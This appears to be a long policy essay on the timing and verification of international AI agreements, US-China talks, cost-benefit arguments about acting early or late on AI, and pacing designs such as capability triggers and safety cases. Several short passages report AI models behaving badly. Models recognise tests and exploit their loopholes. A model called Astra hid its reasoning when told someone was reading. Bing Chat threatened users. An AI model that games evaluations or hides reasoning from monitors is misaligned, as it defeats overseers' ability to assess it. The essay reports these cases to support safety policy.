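All five treaties entered into force, so the table leaves out failed attempts. America's 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy was never adopted. The UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing fissile material for weapons in 1993, and there is still no treaty. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. With these three added, the table has eight attempts, and the median time from proposal to entry into force is between 11 and 25 years.

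But choosing famous treaties also biases the sample toward slow agreements, because quick, modest ones are easy to forget. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the hotline was working by the end of August 1963.

### What inspectors would need

To check a limit on AI training, inspectors have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) begins with a register of AI chips. Companies declare their chips, inspectors visit the data centres to count them, and cameras show whether any are removed. This could start immediately if governments allowed the visits.

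Chips could also prove their location remotely by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since the response time limits how far away a chip can be. This only works if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies a chip, because the chip's owner could use the key to fake its location.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Companies that train models openly use a few huge sites, but someone breaking a treaty might spread the work over many small ones. Renting and smuggling would complicate the chip register. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The forecast predates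 the latest American restrictions. A register of the chips inside China would miss the rented third, so the host countries would have to take part. Declaring smuggled chips would mean admitting to smuggling, so their owners might need an amnesty.

Checking what the chips do is harder, and stricter limits on training require far more exact records of chip use. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 700,000 hours to perform that many. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out a single forbidden run. If the limit were 4 × 10²⁷, roughly what a leading cluster of 2026 can perform, the same data centre would need over 30 years to exceed it.

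Operators could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs to check the record. The inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Another approach is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, the chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other, but the group's outside connection would be too slow for training a model across many groups. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth.

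| Method | How soon, according to Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|
| Visiting data centres and counting chips | Immediately, with access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Likely to be effective; strong precedent |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology, with access |
| Secure processors that watch each chip and resist tampering | One version designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips |
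| Secure hardware to confirm that inspectors test the right model | Minimal versions soon, though existing chips may not withstand attacks by states |
| AI models built to refuse to violate agreements | A few years of research for the models of 2024; possibly extremely difficult for later ones |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they review need years of research, but that governments could probably check compliance with many agreements even at very short notice. This is possible because access can often replace technology. A government that lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centres needs fewer secure processors, but it has to accept the risk of spying. Scher and Thiergart assume that political leaders are committed enough to accept that risk.

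That estimate of "under two years" is now two years old, but the two years began only for work that somebody funded. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by the blogger Dave Friedman, reports that the verification assessment accompanying Plan A states that core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. Under Plan A, governments would nonetheless go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement, covering about 99% of AI compute, in about three years. If the secure processors take two of those years to design and test, factories and inspectors have one year to produce and install them worldwide. That seems very fast, unless governments rely mainly on inspectors at first.

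### Where American and Chinese talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа (*Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*). Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a narrow promise that did not provide for inspections.

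Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a new series of talks that began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, later gave the date as 27 November. Public reports don't yet show whether that meeting took place or produced anything.

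Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the promise on nuclear weapons, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not mention military systems. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, interprets this as caution. Neither government has explained how much human involvement would be enough. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit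 in Miami.

Even the incident channel needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments then have to agree which incidents are serious enough to share, and probably appoint technical staff to share them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

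Later events support McGuire's view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Trump said America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while Beijing wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Bessent, who runs the talks, sees the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so a treaty that reduced this lead would conflict with his policy.

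Friedman's main objection to Plan A starts from this conflict. He argues that a monitoring system can show whether a country has broken its promises but gives the country no reason to make those promises. Somebody has to decide who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites with links to the military. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal preserved America's lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Members of the AI Futures Project seem to agree that the politics are difficult, since by Friedman's account they give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening.

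Inspections can't solve this alone, as an example shows. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100. America thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and China thinks its own chance is 40%, so America will accept only a deal worth at least 80 and China only one worth at least 40. Those demands add up to 120, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. But suppose both governments also believe there is a 25% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves them with nothing, and that a deal would prevent it. Racing is then worth 60 to America and 30 to China, so a deal can satisfy both with 10 left to share.

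In this example, inspections help only once the two governments fear the race. McGuire says dialogue could help both of them understand the risks. Better evidence about who is ahead would also help, because the demands exceed 100 partly because of optimism. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making AI chips, while McGuire says China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up.

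But Friedman underrates how much verification can contribute. Two governments may both want a deal and still refuse it because neither believes the other would comply. That happened in 1963 with a ban on underground nuclear tests, and Scher and Thiergart argue that good verification methods have helped to bring about agreements. Friedman is more convincing on the practical obstacles. American data centres are private property, Congress controls federal spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests in the chip supply chain and would expect something in return for taking part. Each of these negotiations could add to L. A five-year process would also outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

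### The end-2026 deadline

In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. With weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

The campaign suggests several red lines, and governments have made progress on parts of some of them. One would keep nuclear launch decisions away from AI, but the organisers note that China and the United States had already agreed on that principle. Another would prohibit weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes a similar promise, but no text defines it and nobody checks whether it is kept. The incident channel could help after an AI agent attacks a hospital or a power grid, but it doesn't prohibit anyone from releasing the agent.

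A UN resolution inviting negotiations, passed in the last days of December, would meet the organisers' lower target, but the whole negotiation would still have to take place.

The call failed despite having prominent supporters in both countries, including OpenAI's chief scientist, professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Its timetable was much shorter than any in the table of treaties. If governments had opened formal talks on the day of the launch and moved as fast as they did on the Montreal Protocol, the rules would have taken effect in October 2027. At the median pace of the five treaties, they would have taken effect in the summer of 2030. The missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that an agreement is impossible, but it does show that a campaign can't shorten L to fifteen months by asking for it.

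### Which starting dates have already passed

Governments can negotiate and develop verification at the same time. Let N be the time for negotiation, V the time for developing verification, and R the time for ratification and bringing the rules into force. If the engineers wait for a signed treaty before they begin, the lead time is

L = N + V + R.

If both begin together, it is

L = max(N, V) + R.

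With four years of negotiation, three of engineering and one of ratification, L is eight years in the first case and five in the second. If the engineers have already finished and a crisis cuts the talks to one year, L falls to two, about as long as the Montreal Protocol took. These are round numbers, but each component is within the range of the evidence above. Once the engineers are working alongside the diplomats, finishing the inspection methods sooner saves no time unless the negotiations also speed up.

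The table subtracts each lead time from three possible arrival dates for dangerous AI. All dates refer to 1 January.

| AI arrives | L = 2 years | L = 5 years | L = 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2026 (passed) | 2023 (passed) | 2020 (passed) |
| 2031 | 2029 | 2026 (passed) | 2023 (passed) |
| 2040 | 2038 | 2035 | 2032 |

By December 2026, five of the nine latest start dates have passed. A process that begins in January 2027 would be one year late if AI arrives in 2028 and L is two years, or if AI arrives in 2031 and L is five years. It would be four years late in two other cases and seven years late in the fifth.

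Negotiators could make up a year by leaving out whatever they can't yet check, as they did in the 1963 test ban treaty, and starting with the largest declared data centres, where inspectors can count chips without new technology. AI companies could also help by slowing development. If this delayed dangerous AI from 2028 to 2029, an agreement that took two years would be on time again. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two this way, although he wants to use the time for alignment research.

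When an agreement would be four or seven years late, governments have to look for measures that take months. The hotline and the promise about nuclear weapons show that rivals can sometimes agree on such measures quickly. Friedman suggests that the two countries notify each other of incidents, run common tests for the most dangerous capabilities, and allow limited access to declared civilian data centres, perhaps in exchange for looser export controls. These steps might keep an accident from turning into a war and would give officials some practice at inspection, but they would not stop a company from building superintelligence.

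Work on a full agreement would still be worth starting, because AI may arrive later than forecast. Scher and Thiergart point out that many of the inspection methods would also be useful to a government that only wanted to regulate its own companies.

Someone who is confident that AI won't be dangerous before 2040 can wait longer, but with an eight-year lead time, the work still has to begin by January 2032. If engineers are to develop the inspection methods during the talks, they will need funding before there is a treaty to enforce.

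## Acting too early against acting too late

A government that doesn't know whether dangerous AI will arrive in 2029 or 2040 still has to choose whether to start work on an agreement now or later. It can do so by comparing what it would lose by acting too early with what it would lose by acting too late.

### The basic test

Acting now is worthwhile if

p × e × H > C.

Here H is the harm that dangerous AI would do, and p is the chance that the danger arrives before a later start could succeed. In those cases, acting now would avert a share e of the harm. C is the loss that acting now would cause.

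Suppose H is $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Restricting AI development would cost $2 trillion in lost output and avert 40% of the harm. If p is 10%, acting now avoids 0.10 × 0.40 × $100 trillion, or $4 trillion of expected harm, which is twice what it costs. The value of p at which acting breaks even is

p* = C / (e × H) = 2 / (0.40 × 100) = 5%.

A minister with these figures only has to decide whether p is above or below 5%. If one adviser puts p at 10% and another at 60%, both should favour acting despite their disagreement about AI.

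Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a risk from AGI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They may be right that nobody can calibrate it, but a government that decides to wait is acting as if p were below the break-even value, even if it never estimates p.

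A short timeline raises p but can lower e. Suppose a government needs three years to bring rules into force. If it starts in January 2027, the rules apply from January 2030, and if it waits five years, they apply from January 2035. Halstead's August figures were a 60% chance of an automated coder by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2035. If the automated coder is the danger, p is 80%, but there is a 60% chance that even an immediate start would be too late. Starting now helps only if the automated coder arrives between 2030 and 2035, which has a 20% chance, so e can't be more than 25% (20/80), however good the rules are. A very early forecast can therefore weaken the case for a slow measure while strengthening the case for a quick one.

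### When the harm seems to justify anything

Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, the common argument that governments should plan for early AI because being unprepared is worse than being overprepared can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. If H is the death of everyone on Earth, almost any p seems high enough to justify them. In the example, raising H a hundredfold lowers the break-even p from 5% to 0.05%.

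One reply is that a government doesn't need to know H to compare two measures against the same danger. If one measure averts 1% of the harm for $1 billion and another averts 2% for $100 billion, the first averts 50 times as much harm per dollar, however large the harm is. Governments have limited money and attention, so they would still have to rank the measures even if all of them passed the test.

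A large H also doesn't justify a measure that doesn't work. Suppose a pause has a 30% chance of averting half the harm and a 20% chance of adding the same amount. Then e is 15% minus 10%, or 5%. If the two chances are swapped, e is minus 5%, and a larger H makes the pause look worse.

A pause could do damage in several ways. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that development might move to less cooperative countries or into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might leap ahead when the pause ended. People might also conclude that an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one that they needed. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is most worried that international restraint would concentrate power or let authoritarian regimes gain ground. He works at Anthropic but wrote the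 essay in his own name. On balance, he supports serious efforts to make restraint possible.

Acting can also do enormous harm. Safe superintelligence might protect people from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. Carlsmith criticises campaigners who would restrain AI even if the risk of catastrophe were 1% or less, without asking how fast the delay would reduce that risk. He makes the same criticism of demands for something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

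The objection is strongest when p is around one in a million, which is far below current forecasts. Members of the AI Futures Project give AI that outperforms top experts a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Even if such AI had only a 10% chance of causing disaster, the overall chance of disaster would be 3.5 to 6.5%. These forecasts may be wrong, but a government that accepts them isn't acting on a remote possibility.

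### Waiting for better evidence

The basic test ignores what a government might learn by waiting. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody restrains it, it does 100 units of harm. Restraint costs 20 units and reduces the harm by 80%, to 20. Research will show in two years whether the AI is dangerous.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
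|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |
| Act now | 20 + 0.4 × 20 | 28 |
| Wait, and the answer comes in time | 0.4 × (20 + 20) | 16 |
| Wait, and the answer comes too late | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |

If the answer comes in time, waiting is the best choice, because in six cases out of ten the government avoids restraint that it didn't need. If the answer comes too late, waiting is no better than never acting. If q is the chance that a real danger arrives before a later start could succeed, the expected loss from waiting is 16 + 24q, which is below 28 as long as q is below 50%.

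That assumes the researchers always give the right answer. If they were right only three times in four, the expected loss from waiting would be 25 + 18q. Waiting would then be better only if q were below about 17%, so unreliable evidence justifies a short delay at most.

New findings can inform an agreement only if they arrive before the latest date when work on it could start. If dangerous AI arrives in January 2031, findings from 2028 would still be in time for an agreement that takes two years, but anything learned from now on would be too late for one that takes five.

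In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the same problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which does not recommend a policy. But one of its findings weakens the case for waiting, since more time doesn't guarantee better evidence if the tests are getting worse. Models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

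Casper and colleagues argue that much of the evidence will never appear unless governments demand it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, since it had no commercial reason to. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of those successes.

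Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and, later, of opponents of climate policy. Those cases show that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not that any particular critic of AI regulation is using it as one. Casper and colleagues accept that people who ask for evidence-based AI policy are a varied group, but they report that one prominent article calling for it, led by Rishi Bommasani, didn't disclose ties that five of its 17 authors had to companies.

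The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani and his co-authors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", but also call for incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that help people find and study the risks. A law that makes companies report dangerous incidents would suit both groups. It costs little, and legislators can repeal it if the reports are useless.

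### Preparation costs less than restraint

Sarma and colleagues present arguments for and against giving extra weight to the early arrival of transformative AI. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If that doesn't happen until 2050, governments will have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring that would be useful anyway.

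Premature rules, on the other hand, could burden start-ups more than large companies, which can afford to comply. They could also hold back open-source software and the use of AI for defence, and discourage research, a loss that nobody will be able to measure. Such harms are easy to ignore because they are spread thinly and appear late.

Both cases are persuasive because they are about different policies. The first counts the cost of preparing and the second counts the cost of restricting. A government can do one without the other, as this example with invented figures shows:

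| | Preparation | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 billion | $2 trillion |
| Share of the harm averted | 5% | 40% |
| Break-even p if the harm is $100 trillion | 0.1% | 5% |
| Break-even p if the harm is $500 billion | 20% | Never worthwhile |

Preparation here means developing inspection methods, training inspectors and drafting rules. It averts harm only if governments later use it. The 5% assumes a 10% chance that they will, and that they would then avert half the harm. Even so, preparation breaks even at a fiftieth of the probability that restraint needs. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the $100 trillion danger arrives early should pay for the preparation and oppose the restraint.

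The last row is closer to the damage that Amodei fears from a swarm of hacking agents. Restraint that costs $2 trillion would not be worth it to prevent that damage, even if the damage were certain. Only a worse danger, such as the loss of human control, could justify such expensive restraint.

Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". He thinks the case for having the option to slow down is quite strong, but he is much less sure which forms of restraint governments should use. Sarma and colleagues likewise give top priority to investments that would pay off in 2030 or in 2050, such as the ability to test models and forums for international talks. They count strict near-term safety rules among the policies that make sense only if AI arrives soon. Help for workers who lose their jobs can wait until the losses appear, but governments need years to set up the insurance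 and retraining schemes that would deliver it.

Preparation can still go wrong. A government that monitors every large data centre to control AI could use the same system to control people, and Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the dangers of enforcing a pause. Some preparations are also hard to undo. An agency with the power to license every large model will probably defend that power, whereas a research budget can end next year. If a measure is likely to become permanent, an assessment of it should include its drawbacks in the years after people stop wanting it.

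### The lives lost to delay

Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case that restraint has serious downsides. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

He counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they will live another 40 years on average. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means about 1,400 more years. If launching a superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

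(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In practice, developers could also wait while researchers made AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of a fatal launch. Bostrom's equations imply that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

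(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

He sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the formula implies that people who cared only about their own life expectancy would launch a superintelligence with an 18.6% chance of killing them all.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should wait eight months when it starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. If it starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, they shouldn't wait, because too many would die before AI became much safer. This last result changes easily, to a 29-year delay if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and back to no delay if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good.

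The yearly death rate matters just as much. Around the world, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.75% of the population, the rate Carlsmith uses. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so his model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Carlsmith also considers the survival of civilisation, assuming a 0.1% yearly risk of destruction from causes other than AI. The table shows the formula's results at these rates for an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

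| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk without superintelligence | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| People alive today (Carlsmith's rate) | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Civilisation (Carlsmith's rate) | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

The 11-year figure is slightly too high, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The last row assumes that safe superintelligence would remove every other threat to civilisation. Few people expect safety research to keep up a steady pace for 29 years, and Carlsmith expects the gains to justify a delay of at least a few years, perhaps considerably more. As a rule of thumb, he thinks delay is worthwhile as long as each extra year lowers the AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. His main doubt about delay is that other dangers, such as engineered diseases,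 could grow in the meantime.

Carlsmith calls ignoring future generations a glaring moral omission when the whole future is at stake. Counting them still leaves some reasons to hurry. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

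Other critics object to how people will use Bostrom's calculation. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader on the forum LessWrong complained that the paper assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. A reply that appears to be Bostrom's concedes that counting only existing people is probably not the right view overall, but defends studying one part of a complicated question at a time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that it does not, on its own, support any particular policy. Häggström's description still has some basis, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best choice is to develop AGI faster than it otherwise would be.

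Narrower AI might also provide some of the medical benefits without the danger. Carlsmith discusses a proposal to build capable tools that don't combine broad ability with autonomy, although he suspects that people would give up more of AI's benefits than its supporters hope. If such tools cut the death rate, the best delay in Bostrom's model would be longer.

In his paper, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. Until AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have AGI, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, before the gains shrink. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar idea among the common objections to slowing down earlier.

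Bostrom also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous its new system is. The risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and the developer tests the system repeatedly while making it safer. The best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, so the developer can't set the best launch date in advance.

Even a last-minute pause has to be prepared in advance. Bostrom thinks that if the United States and China were about equally advanced in AI, they might both suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. The inspectors would need methods, access and an agreement to enforce before the dangerous systems appeared. Someone who accepts his whole argument against an early pause therefore has good reason to prepare a late one now.

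### Whether to plan for early or late arrival

People who agree on all the probabilities may still disagree about where to put their effort. Some would concentrate on the possibility that advanced AI arrives before 2030, because only people working now can do anything about it, while others would concentrate on later arrival, because governments would then have time to reach an agreement that works.

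Suppose AI has a 40% chance of arriving early and a 60% chance of arriving late, and that a year's work on an agreement raises its chance of success by one percentage point if AI arrives early and by four if it arrives late. Weighted by probability, the gain is 0.4 points from the early case and 2.4 from the late case. The late case contributes six times as much, which seems to support the second side.

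But people can work on the late case in later years too. If they would achieve three quarters of the four points anyway, this year's work adds only one point, which is worth 0.6 after multiplying by the probability. If they would achieve seven eighths, this year's work is worth 0.3, and work on early arrival is better. How much later work can achieve depends on the kind of work. Another paper on why AI is dangerous can probably wait, but training inspectors or building trust between two governments takes years, and people who start late can't fully make up for the lost time.

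Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that, on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritise what they can finish quickly. Carlsmith gives a reason not to give up on acting even if timelines are short. He expects that political will could grow dramatically as AI changes people's lives, and he cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. If visible effects of AI create that will, it could come in 2028 as well as in 2038. Faster progress would make those effects visible sooner, but the danger would also arrive sooner, leaving less time to act.

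Agreement may also be easier than rivals assume. In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of human extinction, and it puts the risk at 60% if its competitor gets there first. If it expects the competitor to rush, it has reason to rush too. But if neither rushes, the risk is 10%, so racing against a competitor that holds back would add 40 percentage points. Each side may therefore prefer to go slowly as long as the other does. A government that assumes its rival will cheat could cause the race it fears. Showing that it is willing to wait could make waiting safer for both.

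The example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government may race whatever the other does. Finding out what each side believes takes far less time than negotiating a treaty, so even people who expect AI to arrive late have reason to do it early.

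## Dates, capability triggers and speed limits

Governments that disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on how to restrain it, because restrictions don't have to begin on a set date. They could begin when a model passes a capability test or when a developer fails to show that a model is safe. They could also begin immediately, in a mild form that only slows progress. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects American policymakers to try to slow AI down before long, but worries that they will pick a flawed method because hardly anyone who calls for pacing has worked out what it would involve.

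| Design | What starts the restriction | Who judges | Main weakness | If AI comes sooner than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | The date | Nobody | The forecast behind it may be wrong | Starts too late |
| Capability trigger | A test result | Whoever runs the tests | Tests miss the capability, or developers drop the promise | Starts sooner, if the tests and rules are ready |
| Safety case | A developer's failure to show that a model is safe | Auditors or a regulator | Auditors accept weak arguments | Still applies, but auditors have less time to learn the job |
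| Speed limit | Nothing; it applies from the outset | Auditors who check how companies use chips and models | Too little delay, or hidden violations | Already in force, but may need tightening |

### Fixed dates

Suppose officials expect dangerous AI in January 2030 and agree to halt the training of more capable models a year earlier. If the danger arrives in July 2028, the halt starts six months after it. If the danger would not have arrived until 2036, the halt starts about seven years before it, and researchers spend those years studying models that may be too weak for them to learn much from. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a premature halt also stops people from learning when the dangerous period will begin. It recommends restrictions that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

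A date has the advantage that nobody has to interpret it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that if the promise is to stop "once the situation is dangerous", that moment may take everyone by surprise and leave too little time to bring in other countries. Rivals also have little reason to believe such a promise, whereas a company that slows down today shows it is serious by losing money. Both points support starting now more than they support picking a date in 2029.

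Westover also suggests a ban on using AI models made after January 2026 for AI research. This rule uses a date but doesn't require a forecast. It would become stricter each month, as the permitted models fell further behind the newest ones.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger doesn't need a forecast, but someone has to measure the capability. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a proposal that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought".

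Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, so a lower value means better predictions. On OpenAI's main evaluation data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

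These gaps are small. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.76 means that the model typically gives the right token a 47% chance, and 0.69 means 50%. Companies would have to agree on measurements precise enough to enforce a limit between the two. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, and other developers test on other data. Pachocki also acknowledges that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit while its models kept gaining dangerous abilities. Presumably that is why he wants other measurements as well.

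The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. If officials need six months to confirm a test result and enforce the restriction, and time horizons double every four months, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, before the restriction takes hold. To stop development before models reach a work-month horizon of 167 hours, officials would have to set the trigger at about 59 hours, but METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

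The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, proposes that aggressive slowing begin no later than the arrival of the automated coder. But the group doesn't want governments simply to wait for that point, because governments may change their minds in the meantime, and AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that an automated coder exists. The group's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start today, but they all support immediate trials of more moderate pacing.

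Companies' safety frameworks already name capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, but the companies wrote these rules and can change them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. In his November essay, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

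Conditions about rivals are understandable, because a company that stops alone loses customers and may not make the world safer. But they allow the least careful company to release all the others from their promises. Pachocki's common limits would avoid this if everyone accepted them. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backs the idea, but The Vanguard USA found no sign of another developer agreeing to it.

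OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows the limits of a voluntary pause. Rodriguez credits the company with pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks, despite the expense, to improve security and run more tests. The testers then found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model after the testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

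### Safety cases

In that situation, a safety case would shift the burden of proof to the developer. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, work stops until the developer answers their objections. Amodei's proposed checkpoints for new models combine a capability trigger with a safety case. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, through an administrative process that limits arbitrary decisions.

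This design depends least on forecasts, because auditors judge a model that already exists. It also rewards developers for making AI safer in ways other than delay, such as choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. In August the AI Futures Project called a version of this design the ideal regime. In that version, independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum.

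The group illustrated this with invented numbers. A takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation cuts that chance to about 40%, the lowest the United States can reach while staying ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, this comes to a limit of roughly 1% per company per month, which gives a combined risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If regulation stretches the takeoff to 30 months, however, the same monthly limit permits a combined risk of 1 − 0.99^90, or 60%. The regulator would have to lower the limit as the takeoff got longer to keep the total risk from rising.

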